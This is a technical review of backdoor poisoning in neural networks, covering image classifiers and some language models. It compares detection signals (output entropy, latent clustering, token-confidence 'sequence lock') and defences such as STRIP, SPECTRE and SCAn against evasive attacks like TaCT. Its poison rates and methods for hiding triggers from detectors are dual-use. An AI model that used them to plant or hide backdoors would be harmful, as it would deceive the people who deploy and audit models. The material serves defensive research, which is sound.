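# Backdoor attacks designed to hide their confidence and entropy signatures

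## How confidence and entropy expose a backdoored classifier

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that an attacker plants before the model goes into use. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly but gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017. Backdoors have since spread beyond image models. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) backdoored language models using the length of the input alone as the trigger. Most defences, however, target image classifiers. A backdoored image classifier tends to be unusually certain about triggered inputs, and its internal representation of them tends to differ from that of ordinary inputs in the same class.

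### A ten-digit example

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a backdoored classifier on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digit images, to sort the digits into ten classes. They stamped a nine-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training images and changed all 600 labels to 7. The trained network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, about the same as a clean model (98.62%), and classified 99.86% of the digits with the square as 7.

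The square is the trigger and 7 is the target class. The poison rate, the share of the training set that the attacker altered, is 1.2%. Clean accuracy is 98.86%. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class, is 99.86%. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, allow a stricter version that counts a prediction only if the model's confidence also exceeds a set threshold. An attacker who has to meet that condition has less room to lower the model's confidence on triggered inputs.

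Poison rates can be far lower than 1.2%. Chen and colleagues added about 50 samples to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 and still reached an ASR above 90%. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the attack either, so a buyer who tests the model on ordinary validation images won't detect the backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained digit classifiers for all 90 pairs of source and target digit, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

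Papers on backdoors assume one of two attackers. The data-only attacker can alter part of the training data but does not control the training. Chen and colleagues assume an especially weak version, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. The training-control attacker trains or edits the model and hands over the result. Gu and colleagues assume that a customer outsources training to this attacker, who may change the learning rate or even set the network's weights by hand, as long as the finished model passes the customer's accuracy check. NIST calls these two capabilities "training data control" and "model control". To hide the backdoor, a training-control attacker can add a term to the training objective that penalizes any difference inside the model between triggered and clean inputs, whereas a data-only attacker can only choose images and labels, and the result depends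 on the victim's ordinary training.

### Confidence and entropy in numbers

For each image the classifier outputs ten probabilities that sum to one. Its confidence is the largest of them. Prediction entropy measures how spread out all ten are:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₀ ln p₁₀)

Entropy is in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with the base-2 logarithm, which Gao and colleagues use. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The entropy values below assume that the top class gets a given probability and the other nine share the rest evenly.

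| Top class | Each other class | Entropy (nats) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 0.40 | 0.067 | 1.99 | 2.87 |
| 0.10 (uniform) | 0.10 | 2.30 | 3.32 |

Triggered inputs usually belong near the top of this table. When Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, their backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. To find the reason, Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *HaS-Nets*, inserted a three-neuron layer just before the output and plotted each input as a point in space throughout training. With each pass over the data, the poisoned inputs moved further from the clean ones and from the boundaries between classes. A point far from every boundary gets a high probability, and only a large disturbance can change its class.

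High confidence alone is a poor sign of a backdoor, because a good classifier is also nearly certain about a cleanly written 7. Corrupting the image lowers the classifier's confidence in a clean digit but not in a triggered one.

### STRIP, a test by overlay

Gao and colleagues' STRIP defence uses this to check each input while the model is in use. It needs only the model's output probabilities and a small set of clean images.

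1. The defender makes N copies of the incoming image (100 in the main experiments) and blends each with a different clean image, drawn at random.
2. The model classifies the N blends. The defender computes the entropy of each prediction and averages the results.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the defender flags the input as triggered.

The defender has never seen the trigger, so the threshold has to come from clean data. The defender runs the same procedure on clean images, fits a normal distribution to their entropies, and sets the threshold at the percentile that would flag a chosen share of those images. That share is the false rejection rate (FRR), usually 1%. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs that pass as clean, and only an experimenter who has triggered inputs can measure it.

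On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, clean inputs averaged 0.97 bits with a standard deviation of 0.30 for one small trigger, so the threshold for a 1% FRR was 0.28 bits. The highest entropy among 2,000 triggered images was below a hundred-millionth of a bit, which gave an FAR of 0%. The FAR was also 0% on a set of German traffic signs. For the digit classifier with the corner square, 1.85% of triggered digits passed the test at an FRR of 1%, and reducing that to 0.75% required an FRR of 3%. The paper claims an overall FAR below 1%, which holds for the average of 0.46% but not for this trigger. However, most of the triggered CIFAR-10 images that passed the test also failed to reach the target class, so the FAR somewhat overstates the danger.

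The digits are harder because of the formula STRIP uses. Gao and colleagues describe STRIP as a measure of how randomly the predicted class changes from blend to blend, but they compute the average uncertainty within each prediction. A model that classified one blend as a 3 and the next as a 5, each time with full confidence, would score close to zero. Clean digits come fairly near to this. Their predicted classes vary widely under the overlay, yet their average entropy is only 0.196 bits, about the same as a single prediction at 0.98 confidence. That leaves little room for a threshold between clean and triggered inputs.

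Other work, such as *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), reproduces the basic effect. The paper reports that the entropies of triggered inputs bunch near zero in an MNIST model retrained without any attempt at concealment. Gao (2019) extended the test to text and audio under the name STRIP-ViTA. At an FRR of 3%, the average FAR was 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio.

### Why the trigger survives the overlay

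Blending an 8 with a 3 leaves two faint digits and no good basis for confidently classifying the image as either. The trigger square is in the bottom-right corner, which Gu and colleagues checked is dark in every clean MNIST image, so blending in a clean image can dim the square but puts nothing in its place.

In photographs the corner is not empty, so the explanation must lie in what the network has learned. During training the trigger appeared on many different images, always with the same label, so it was the only feature that reliably predicted that label. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, measured this effect on traffic signs. They pasted the trigger onto random images that belong to no class, and the network assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class, even when the poison consisted of just 200 images from a single source class. Such a trigger is enough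 to produce the target label, whatever surrounds it. STRIP relies on this dominance, so Gao and colleagues excluded triggers that work only on certain source classes from the attacks they set out to stop.

### Latent representations and clustering defences

The second trace is in the latent representation, the output of the network's second-to-last layer. This representation summarizes the input, and the final layer does little more than convert it into class scores. In ResNet-20, a small network common in this research, it consists of 64 numbers, so every image becomes a point in a 64-dimensional space.

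A clustering defence uses these points to clean a suspect training set. The defender trains a model on the data, collects the points of all images labelled 7, and checks whether they form one cloud or two. Genuine sevens should form one cloud, but an 8 with a square in the corner that is also labelled 7 tends to land elsewhere, because the network relies on different features to assign the label. Gu and colleagues had earlier seen a hint of this in their traffic-sign model, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. The defender deletes the suspicious cloud and trains a new model on the remaining data. NIST notes that this kind of cleaning works better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large share of the data.

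Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, score such defences with four measures:

- The elimination rate is the share of payload samples (training images with the trigger and the target label) that the defence removes.
- The sacrifice rate is the share of clean samples that it removes by mistake.
- The ASR after retraining is the success rate against the new model.
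- The silhouette score measures how distinct the poisoned and clean groups are.

The elimination rate alone does not show whether a model is safe, because the amount of poison a backdoor needs varies too much between attacks. Qi and colleagues planted 150 payload samples in CIFAR-10 and applied Spectral Signature, an early defence of this family. Against BadNets, which uses a small patch as its trigger, the defence removed 98.0% of the payload samples and 4.2% of the clean ones, and the ASR fell from 99.9% to 1.3%. Against an attack whose trigger changes from image to image, it removed 87.8% of the payload samples, but the roughly 18 that survived were enough to give an ASR of 72.4% after retraining. Against another attack with image-specific triggers, removing only 63.5% cut the ASR to 1.1%.

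A sample's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other members of its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. If a = 2 and b = 4, the score is 0.5. When the groups overlap completely, the average score is near zero. Qi and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, although the score is negative for a sample that lies closer to the other group. The BadNets patch scored 0.47. Computing the score requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so researchers can use it to compare attacks, but defenders in the field can't use it.

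### Two signs that can come apart

Output certainty and latent separation often occur together, but neither implies the other. The final layer of a ten-class ResNet-20 reduces 64 numbers to ten scores, so a point can move in at least 54 independent directions without changing any score. Poisoned samples can lie far from the genuine sevens along those directions and still receive the same probabilities. If a triggered image instead lies among the genuine sevens, the cluster test won't flag it, but the overlay test may, because it feeds the network blended images whose latent points can lie elsewhere.

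Qi and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same attacks. In one attack, the trigger is a picture blended over the whole image at 20% opacity. SPECTRE, the strongest of the four clustering defences they tried, eliminated 96.4% of this attack's payload samples. STRIP caught only 14.3% of its triggered test images while rejecting 10% of clean ones, which is little better than flagging at random. Against a patch-based attack that they had designed to defeat clustering, SPECTRE eliminated none of the payload samples, while STRIP caught 99.9% of the triggered test images. This gap is partly due to the two defences being measured on different samples, because the attack uses fainter triggers in the training data than at test time. STRIP caught 21.3% of the triggered training images.

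STRIP failed on the faint picture, but it had succeeded against a similar whole-image trigger in an earlier experiment. Gao and colleagues tested that trigger on CIFAR-10 at 30% opacity and reported no errors of either kind. Their backdoor had an ASR of 99.98%, compared with 89.0% in the later experiment. The networks also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the idea that entropy under overlay is lower when a model has learned its trigger more strongly.

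Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can remove these signs. Designers of clustering defences have generally assumed that a working backdoor leaves a separable signature, because the model has to learn the trigger as a strong feature in its own right. Ali and colleagues attribute the signature to how attackers usually label their poisoned samples, with all the probability on the target class. Qi and colleagues argue that poisoned data alone can suppress it, though this lowers the attack's success rate. A fourth view is that the anomaly only moves elsewhere. For example, Gao and colleagues trained a model to make uncertain predictions on overlaid triggers and found that its entropy on clean images became abnormally high.

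## The view that every backdoor leaves a separable signature

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reported that all backdoor attacks known at the time left a detectable trace in the network's latent representation. They argued that this makes undetectable attacks harder to design, because the attacker would need a trigger that ordinary training never turns into such a trace. Defences still build on this idea. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which removes backdoors by making a model unlearn them, assumes that a trigger gives payload samples a shared feature and so aligns their latent representations.

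### Why payload samples should stand apart

The class scores depend only on the latent representation, so a triggered 8 that the network classifies as a 7 can't have the same representation as an ordinary 8. However, a clustering defence compares the triggered 8 with genuine 7s, and the attack would work just as well if the triggered 8's representation were in the middle of theirs. The separability view therefore requires a reason why it would be separate from them, and Qi and colleagues describe two.

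One reason to expect a separable signature is that the trigger has to dominate the image's other features. If a backdoor makes a network classify a triggered 8 as a 7, the image still has all the features that the network associates with eights, so the network has to give the trigger enough weight to overpower them. Genuine sevens don't contain this strong signal, so it moves the triggered samples away from them as a group. Tran and colleagues add that training favours a strong signal, since the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. Their detection method failed on the raw pixels but worked on the learned representation, which suggests that the network had amplified the trigger.

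The other is that the network learns a shortcut, assigning the target class whenever it detects the trigger and ignoring the rest of the image. Recognizing a handwritten 7 and a square in the corner are then unrelated tasks, and training does not encourage the network to represent them similarly.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) give a somewhat different account, in which the network uses both the trigger and the features of the original class. The network still has to tell real 8s from real 7s, so a triggered 8 should stay fairly close to the real 8s. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with triggered 4s, 5s and 6s. The triggered digits lay near the genuine 4s, 5s and 6s, which is hard to reconcile with a shortcut that ignores the rest of the image.

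### Tests for a second group

In Activation Clustering, the defence that Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose, the defender reduces the latent representations of each class to ten dimensions and runs k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, here two. K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender needs a further test. The paper tries three:

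- **Relative size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, whereas most classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15.
- **Silhouette score.** Here the score compares the two clusters that k-means found, so the defender can compute it. The paper suggests a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. Two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10, though, and clean classes scored up to 0.11.
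- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the removed images. It should give clean images their existing label and payload samples their original class. This was the most reliable test.

With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% when run on raw pixels. It made no errors on a traffic sign dataset or a film review dataset. The method works only if the payload samples form their own cluster and make up less than half of the class. The experiments also poisoned a large share of the target class, about 10% to 33%. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the training data to avoid detection, since the payload samples would have to resemble the target class in latent space whatever architecture and training settings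 the victim chose, but they said this needed more work.

Tran and colleagues' defence, Spectral Signatures, doesn't require a visible cluster. For each class, the defender finds the direction v in which the latent points vary most (the top singular vector of the centred data) and gives each image an outlier score:

τ = ((h − h̄) · v)²

Here h is the image's latent representation and h̄ is the class average. The defender removes the highest-scoring images and retrains from scratch. The number removed is 1.5 times the maximum number of payload samples expected.

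The method works if v points roughly from the clean samples towards the payload samples. If a fraction ε of the class is poison and the two group averages lie a distance Δ apart, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. This has to outweigh the natural variation. Tran and colleagues prove that detection succeeds if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 10% poison, the gap has to be at least 7.7 standard deviations, and with 1% it has to be 24.5. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the method can also succeed with smaller gaps.

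In CIFAR-10, each class has 5,000 training images. When Tran and colleagues added 500 payload samples to one class, the defence left at most seven in any of the main tests. When they added 250, it left up to 57. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean model makes the same error. They also merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to increase natural variation within the class, and the defence still removed every triggered car labelled as a pet.

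### Whitening for fainter signatures

Spectral Signatures fails when fewer samples are poisoned. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) used a single coloured pixel as the trigger and found that 125 payload samples were enough for an attack success rate (ASR) of 63%. Between about 64 and 256 payload samples, Spectral Signatures removed clean images instead of poisoned ones, and the retrained model had a higher ASR than with no defence.

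The top singular vector can miss poisoned samples because they often differ from clean ones in a direction where the clean data vary little. Suppose clean points have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 3% of all points are poisoned, which shifts them by 6 in the second direction. The poisoned points raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 2, but the variance in the first direction is 100. The top singular vector therefore lies along the first direction and doesn't separate the poisoned points from the clean ones.

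SPECTRE corrects for this by whitening the data, which means rescaling them so that the clean points have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the variances become 1 and about 2, and the top singular vector now points towards the poison.

The defender doesn't know which points are clean, so the rescaling has to use a robust estimate of the clean points' covariance, one that a small share of arbitrary points can't distort much. An ordinary estimate would include the poisoned points, so rescaling by it would bring both variances to 1 and erase the signature. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs cases in which the filter fails without whitening, or with whitening by an ordinary estimate, even though the gap is large enough for SPECTRE to work.

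The last step is a new outlier score. An attacker can divide the payload samples among several triggers, which spreads the signature over several directions. SPECTRE therefore weights all directions according to how much excess variance they show:

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

In this formula, h̃ is the whitened representation, Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened points, I is the identity matrix and ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction. With α = 0, the score depends only on a point's distance from the centre. With a very large α, it depends only on the top direction, where the variance is largest. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In a test with 250 payload samples split between two pixels, this setting left 30 of the samples, compared with 69 for distance alone and 97 for the top direction alone.

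SPECTRE has more conditions than the older methods:

- The clean representations have to be close to normally distributed.
- The class has to contain enough samples. The number required grows with the square of the dimension, and in these experiments each class had 5,000 images with 4,096-dimensional representations. SPECTRE therefore first projects the data onto k dimensions.
- The value of k has to suit the data. If k is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates the poison. If it is too large, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable, and in one test k = 60 failed completely. The method includes a procedure for choosing k.
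- The defender has to assume a poison fraction and identify the target class.

The published abstract of *SPECTRE* claims that the defence completely removes backdoors "whenever the benchmark backdoor attacks are successful". This is the strongest form of the separability view, because it implies that any poison strong enough to implant a working backdoor can be detected.

### Results on six conventional attacks

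Qi and colleagues, who went on to challenge this view, also provide some of the best evidence for it. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 150 payload samples from each of six existing attacks. These were BadNets, Blend (the faint whole-image picture), ISSBA, Dynamic, CL and TaCT. ISSBA and Dynamic use image-specific triggers. CL, a clean-label attack, poisons only images that already belong to the target class. TaCT, covered in the next section, uses a trigger that works only on one source class. Without a defence, the ASR was between 89.0% and 99.9%.

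| Attack | Silhouette score | Removed by Spectral Signatures | Removed by Activation Clustering | Removed by SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.8% |
| Dynamic | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| CL | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100.0% | 1.6% |
| ISSBA | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.0% |
| TaCT | 0.29 | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% | 1.7% |
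| Blend | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96.4% of the payload samples in every case and lost only 0.2% of the clean data. The attacks use very different triggers, so this is good evidence that conventional poisoning usually produces separation.

The weaker defences had already failed on some of these attacks. Activation Clustering removed none of the payload samples from Blend or ISSBA, and SCAn, a more elaborate cluster test, removed none from Blend. These failures don't prove that the groups overlap, since SPECTRE found the same samples. The amount of poison partly explains the failures. With 300 payload samples instead of 150, Activation Clustering removed 85.3% of Blend's, but still none of ISSBA's.

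SPECTRE's results also somewhat overstate how well it would work in practice. Qi and colleagues trained each model with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) and reported whichever result was better for the defence. A real defender wouldn't know which to choose. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, SPECTRE removed none of the payload samples of Blend, Dynamic or TaCT. Spectral Signatures removed between 70.9% and 97.5% of them, along with 17.8% of the clean data, so the attacks did leave a detectable signature. SPECTRE removes samples only from the class it identifies as the target, so choosing the wrong class would explain why it removed none.

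Other attacks fit the view less well. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the target class contained 800 images, of which 100 were poisoned. Spectral Signatures flagged 135 images but found no poisoned ones for most pairs of source and target class, even though the experimenters specified which class to search. Their plots also showed little separation. *Just Rotate it* (2022), which uses an object's rotation as the trigger, found that separation could depend on the network's random starting weights. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 separates poorly. SPECTRE later handled single-pixel triggers, so that case shows the limits of an older method. The hidden-trigger result may have the same explanation, since it relies on Spectral Signatures and a visual check.

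### A theory of the trigger detector

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse a model that is small enough to solve exactly. The data form two Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of the source class, shifts each point by a distance α in the trigger direction and changes its label to the target class. The classifier is a single quadratic neuron:

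f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

If β = 0, this is an ordinary linear classifier. Otherwise, the neuron also responds to the square of the input's position along a feature direction u. In the feature-learning case, u is aligned with the trigger, after adjustment for the data's covariance.

In the linear case, training gives the trigger direction a weight proportional to πα. The trigger shifts an input by α in that direction, so the input's score changes in proportion to πα². To keep the same ASR with less poison, the attacker has to hold πα² constant, so α must scale as π^(−1/2).

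In the feature-learning case, β is zero on clean data, and the poison makes it grow in proportion to πα². The neuron then multiplies β by the square of the trigger's displacement, so the score changes in proportion to πα⁴. As π shrinks, the required α therefore grows only as π^(−1/4).

If the attacker has 100 times fewer payload samples, the trigger has to be 10 times stronger against the linear model (the square root of 100), but only about 3.2 times stronger against the feature-learning neuron (the fourth root of 100).

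Seddik and Seddik confirmed both exponents by fitting the two models to samples from Gaussian distributions matched to image datasets. A full neural network also needed a weaker trigger when it learned its features than when its features were fixed. Fixing u in advance is a simplification, and when they trained u along with everything else, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum.

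The theory partly supports the dominance explanation, because it shows that the poison creates a detector that would not otherwise exist. It doesn't show that the payload samples form a separate cluster, and Seddik and Seddik did not measure whether they do. When they write that the attack leaves no first-order signature, they mean that clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π².

In Tran and colleagues' variance formula, the poison contributes roughly εΔ² to the variance. In the example, with 100 times fewer payload samples and a trigger 3.2 times stronger, this contribution falls to a tenth along the trigger direction. But after the neuron squares its input, Δ grows by a factor of 10 instead of 3.2, so the contribution stays the same. Fewer payload samples could therefore make the signature fainter in one layer of a network and leave it intact in another. The formula applies only when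 every triggered training sample has the target label, so it doesn't cover attackers who label some of them correctly.

### The confidence signature in language models

The other trace, unusual certainty, also appears in language models. These models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ConfGuard* that a backdoored model produces the attacker's chosen sentence with almost complete confidence in every token, a pattern they call "sequence lock". In ordinary text, the probability drops wherever several continuations are plausible.

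They attribute the effect to repetition. If 10% of 10,000 training examples have the attacker's sentence as their answer, three passes over the data train the model on that sentence 3,000 times and on each clean example three times.

ConfGuard flags an output when it contains more than ten consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99. Wang and colleagues tested it on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with three datasets and five ways of triggering the backdoor. Depending on the model and dataset, it caught an average of 94.1% to 99.8% of the backdoored outputs and wrongly flagged an average of 1.4% to 18.6% of the clean ones. These averages are for one target sentence, and with another it flagged up to 60.1% of clean outputs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model with the most false alarms had seen similar questions in training.

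*SpecGuard* (2026) measures a different change in the output. It uses speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller draft model propose tokens that the main model accepts or rejects. If the draft model is clean, an active backdoor usually makes the main model reject more of the proposed tokens. *SpecGuard* argues that a more successful backdoor causes a larger shift and is therefore easier to detect, much as the dominance explanation predicts for latent space.

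Wang and colleagues did not test attackers who try to lower the model's confidence. They used five existing attacks, and in each experiment every payload sample had the same fixed sentence as its answer, the condition most likely to produce sequence lock. When they varied the poison rate, detection on one dataset was weak at low rates and approached 100% only at a rate of about 15%. An attacker who used less poison or varied the wording of the target sentence might produce a weaker signal.

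## Source-specific triggers and the improved cluster test

If a backdoor is detectable because its trigger overpowers everything else in the image, an attacker could try to plant a trigger that works only in combination with the rest of the image. Tang and colleagues built such an attack, called TaCT (targeted contamination attack). Its trigger works on images of one source class, and triggered images from other classes keep their correct labels. In their example, a face-recognition system mistakes a crooked system administrator for the chief executive when the administrator shows the trigger, but still recognizes everyone else who shows it.

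### Training a trigger for one class

Taking all the payload samples from one class does not, on its own, make a trigger source-specific. Tang and colleagues first tried this on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. They put a trigger on 200 images of one kind of sign and labelled them as another kind. The trained model misclassified 99.6% of triggered images from the source class, but also 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. The network had largely learned the trigger as a shortcut, although the trigger had appeared on only one kind of sign during training.

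TaCT therefore adds conservatism samples, which Tang and colleagues call cover images. These are images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. A network that assigned the target label to every image with the trigger would misclassify them. To fit both these and the payload samples, the network has to assign the target label only when the trigger appears with features of the source class.

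A few conservatism samples are enough to make the trigger mostly source-specific. When payload samples made up 2% of the training set and conservatism samples 0.1% (about 40 images), the trigger worked on 97.0% of source-class images and 12.1% of images from other classes. With 1% conservatism samples, the figures were 98.0% and 4.7%.

### Why the overlay breaks the prediction

STRIP overlays an input with random clean images and flags it if the predictions stay too certain. A simplified model shows why this works less well against TaCT. Suppose the network predicts the target class when the total evidence for it exceeds 1.5, and the trigger and the source-class features each contribute 1 at full strength. A triggered source-class image scores 2, so the network predicts the target class. Blending that image in equal parts with one from another class halves both contributions, so the total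 falls to 1 and the network no longer predicts the target class. It is then about as uncertain as it is about a blend of two clean images, so the entropy rises into the range of clean inputs.

A conventional trigger doesn't depend on the rest of the image, so its threshold can be much lower, such as 0.4. The trigger still exceeds that threshold at half strength, so the prediction stays certain.

### Four defences against TaCT

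Tang and colleagues tested four defences on GTSRB, using 800 payload samples from one source class and 400 conservatism samples from two other classes. Besides STRIP and Activation Clustering, they tried:

- **Neural Cleanse**, which searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign any image to a given class, and flags classes for which this pattern is abnormally small.
- **SentiNet**, which cuts out the part of an image that most influences its classification and pastes it onto other images to see whether their labels change too.

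The tests of Neural Cleanse and Activation Clustering used 1,376 backdoored models, one for each combination of 43 target classes and 32 versions of the trigger. The tests of STRIP and SentiNet used 4,000 images, half with the trigger. The defences were also tested on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 payload samples and 1,500 conservatism samples from three classes.

The table shows the share of clean classes or clean inputs that each defence wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. Random guessing would give 95%.

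| Defence | GTSRB, conventional attack | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, conventional attack | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| STRIP, source-class overlays only | – | 54.2% | – | 11.3% |

Neural Cleanse did about as well as random guessing. At its usual threshold, it flagged 3,185 classes on GTSRB, of which 89 (2.8%) were the real target, compared with 2.3% expected by chance. SentiNet failed even though the experimenters gave it the exact trigger. STRIP and Activation Clustering also failed on GTSRB but kept much of their detection power on CIFAR-10.

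Tang and colleagues also plotted the target class along the two directions in which its latent representations varied most. Payload samples from a conventional attack formed a separate group, whereas TaCT's mixed with the genuine images. But the representations in their GTSRB model have 512 dimensions, so groups that overlap in two of them may still be far apart in others. Tang and colleagues stated that Spectral Signatures fails against TaCT as well, but published no figures for it.

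### Whether STRIP can catch source-specific triggers

Gao and colleagues excluded source-specific triggers from STRIP's threat model, but they still tested one. On CIFAR-10, they made seven of the ten classes source classes and used horses as the target. The trigger worked on 98.2% of source-class images, and on 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks, the two remaining classes. The entropies of triggered source-class inputs still followed a visibly different distribution from those of clean inputs, and they suggested that inputs with extremely low entropy were the most likely to carry the trigger. They acknowledged that a defender would need some triggered samples to use this difference, and that STRIP appears to be ineffective without them.

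They also questioned whether attackers would want such a backdoor. An attacker who only needs to fool the model on particular inputs could use adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to cause an error, without tampering with the training. This argument is weaker against TaCT, whose trigger works on a whole class without a new calculation for each image.

Tang and colleagues replied that STRIP is less likely to succeed as the number of classes grows. An overlay preserves the source-class features best when the added image also comes from a source class. If STRIP draws 100 overlays evenly from all classes, about 70 come from source classes in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but only about 10 do in a 10-class task with a single source class, and two or three in a 43-class task. Gao and colleagues had therefore tested an unusually easy case. The results are also consistent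 with this argument, since STRIP wrongly flagged 21.6% of clean inputs on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 75.4% on GTSRB, which has 43.

The number of classes can't be the whole explanation. When Tang and colleagues took every overlay from the source class, which removes this handicap, STRIP still wrongly flagged 54.2% of clean inputs on GTSRB and 11.3% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the remaining errors to blending, which destroys some source-class features. In the simplified model above, a source-class overlay restores the features to full strength but leaves the trigger at half strength, for a total of 1.5, exactly at the threshold. The two experiments also used different images and different numbers of conservatism samples, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

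### SCAn, a better test for two groups

For those who believe that backdoors leave a separable signature, TaCT exposes a weakness in the tests but doesn't refute the principle. The payload samples still come from a different class, and the network has to recognize that class to respond to the trigger selectively. Tang and colleagues hold this view. They argue that an attacker always merges two sets of images under one label, and that a good enough test should be able to tell them apart. Their test is the Statistical Contamination Analyzer, or SCAn.

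SCAn treats each latent representation r as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + ε

The identity μ is the same for every image in a clean class. The variation ε covers everything else, such as lighting, pose or facial expression. SCAn assumes the variation follows the same distribution in every class, since a smile changes one person's face much as it changes another's. A poisoned class has two identities, one for the genuine images and one for the payload samples.

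The test has four steps:

1. The defender uses a small set of clean images from all classes to estimate S, the covariance of the variation.
2. For each class in the training data, SCAn looks for the best division into two groups. It starts from a random division, computes the two group averages, reassigns each image to the group that fits it better, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.
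3. It calculates how much better two groups fit the class than one.
4. It compares this figure across classes and flags any class that lies more than about 7.4 robust standard deviations from the median.

The figure in the third step is a likelihood ratio:

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)]

Here μ is the identity of the whole class and μⱼ is the identity of the group that contains the image. Each term in the sum measures how much closer the image lies to the centre of its group than to the centre of the class. If a fraction p of the n images in a class are payload samples, and the two groups lie Δ standard deviations apart, J is roughly np(1 − p)Δ². With 1,000 images, 10% payload samples and a gap of three standard deviations, J is about 810. Even a clean class fits two groups slightly better than one, so SCAn compares classes with each other.

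SCAn's advantage over Activation Clustering comes from the matrix S⁻¹, which gives less weight to directions that vary a lot anyway, such as lighting. The k-means step in Activation Clustering doesn't do this. SPECTRE's whitening does, but it estimates the covariance from the suspect class alone, while SCAn uses clean images from all classes.

Against TaCT, SCAn caught 95% of the poisoned classes while wrongly flagging 0.15% of clean classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. It worked with a clean set as small as 0.3% of the data, and with up to 17% of the images in that set poisoned. Clean classes containing two natural groups didn't cause false alarms. In a face dataset, people with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes, but well below the poisoned ones. Tang and colleagues also used a month of computing time to adjust a trigger over 10,000 rounds, but couldn't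 meaningfully lower its SCAn score.

### Later tests of TaCT

Qi and colleagues tested TaCT as one of six conventional attacks on CIFAR-10. They used far less poison than Tang and colleagues, with 150 payload samples and 150 conservatism samples, and still reached an ASR of 96.5%. SCAn removed all the payload samples, as SPECTRE did, and the ASR fell to 0.5% after retraining. However, SCAn also discarded 4.9% of the clean data.

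The older defences did worse. Spectral Signatures missed roughly 56 payload samples, which were enough to keep the ASR at 96.4%. Activation Clustering's removal rate averaged 33.1% over three runs, and the average ASR of 65.2% after retraining suggests that it worked in one run and failed in the other two.

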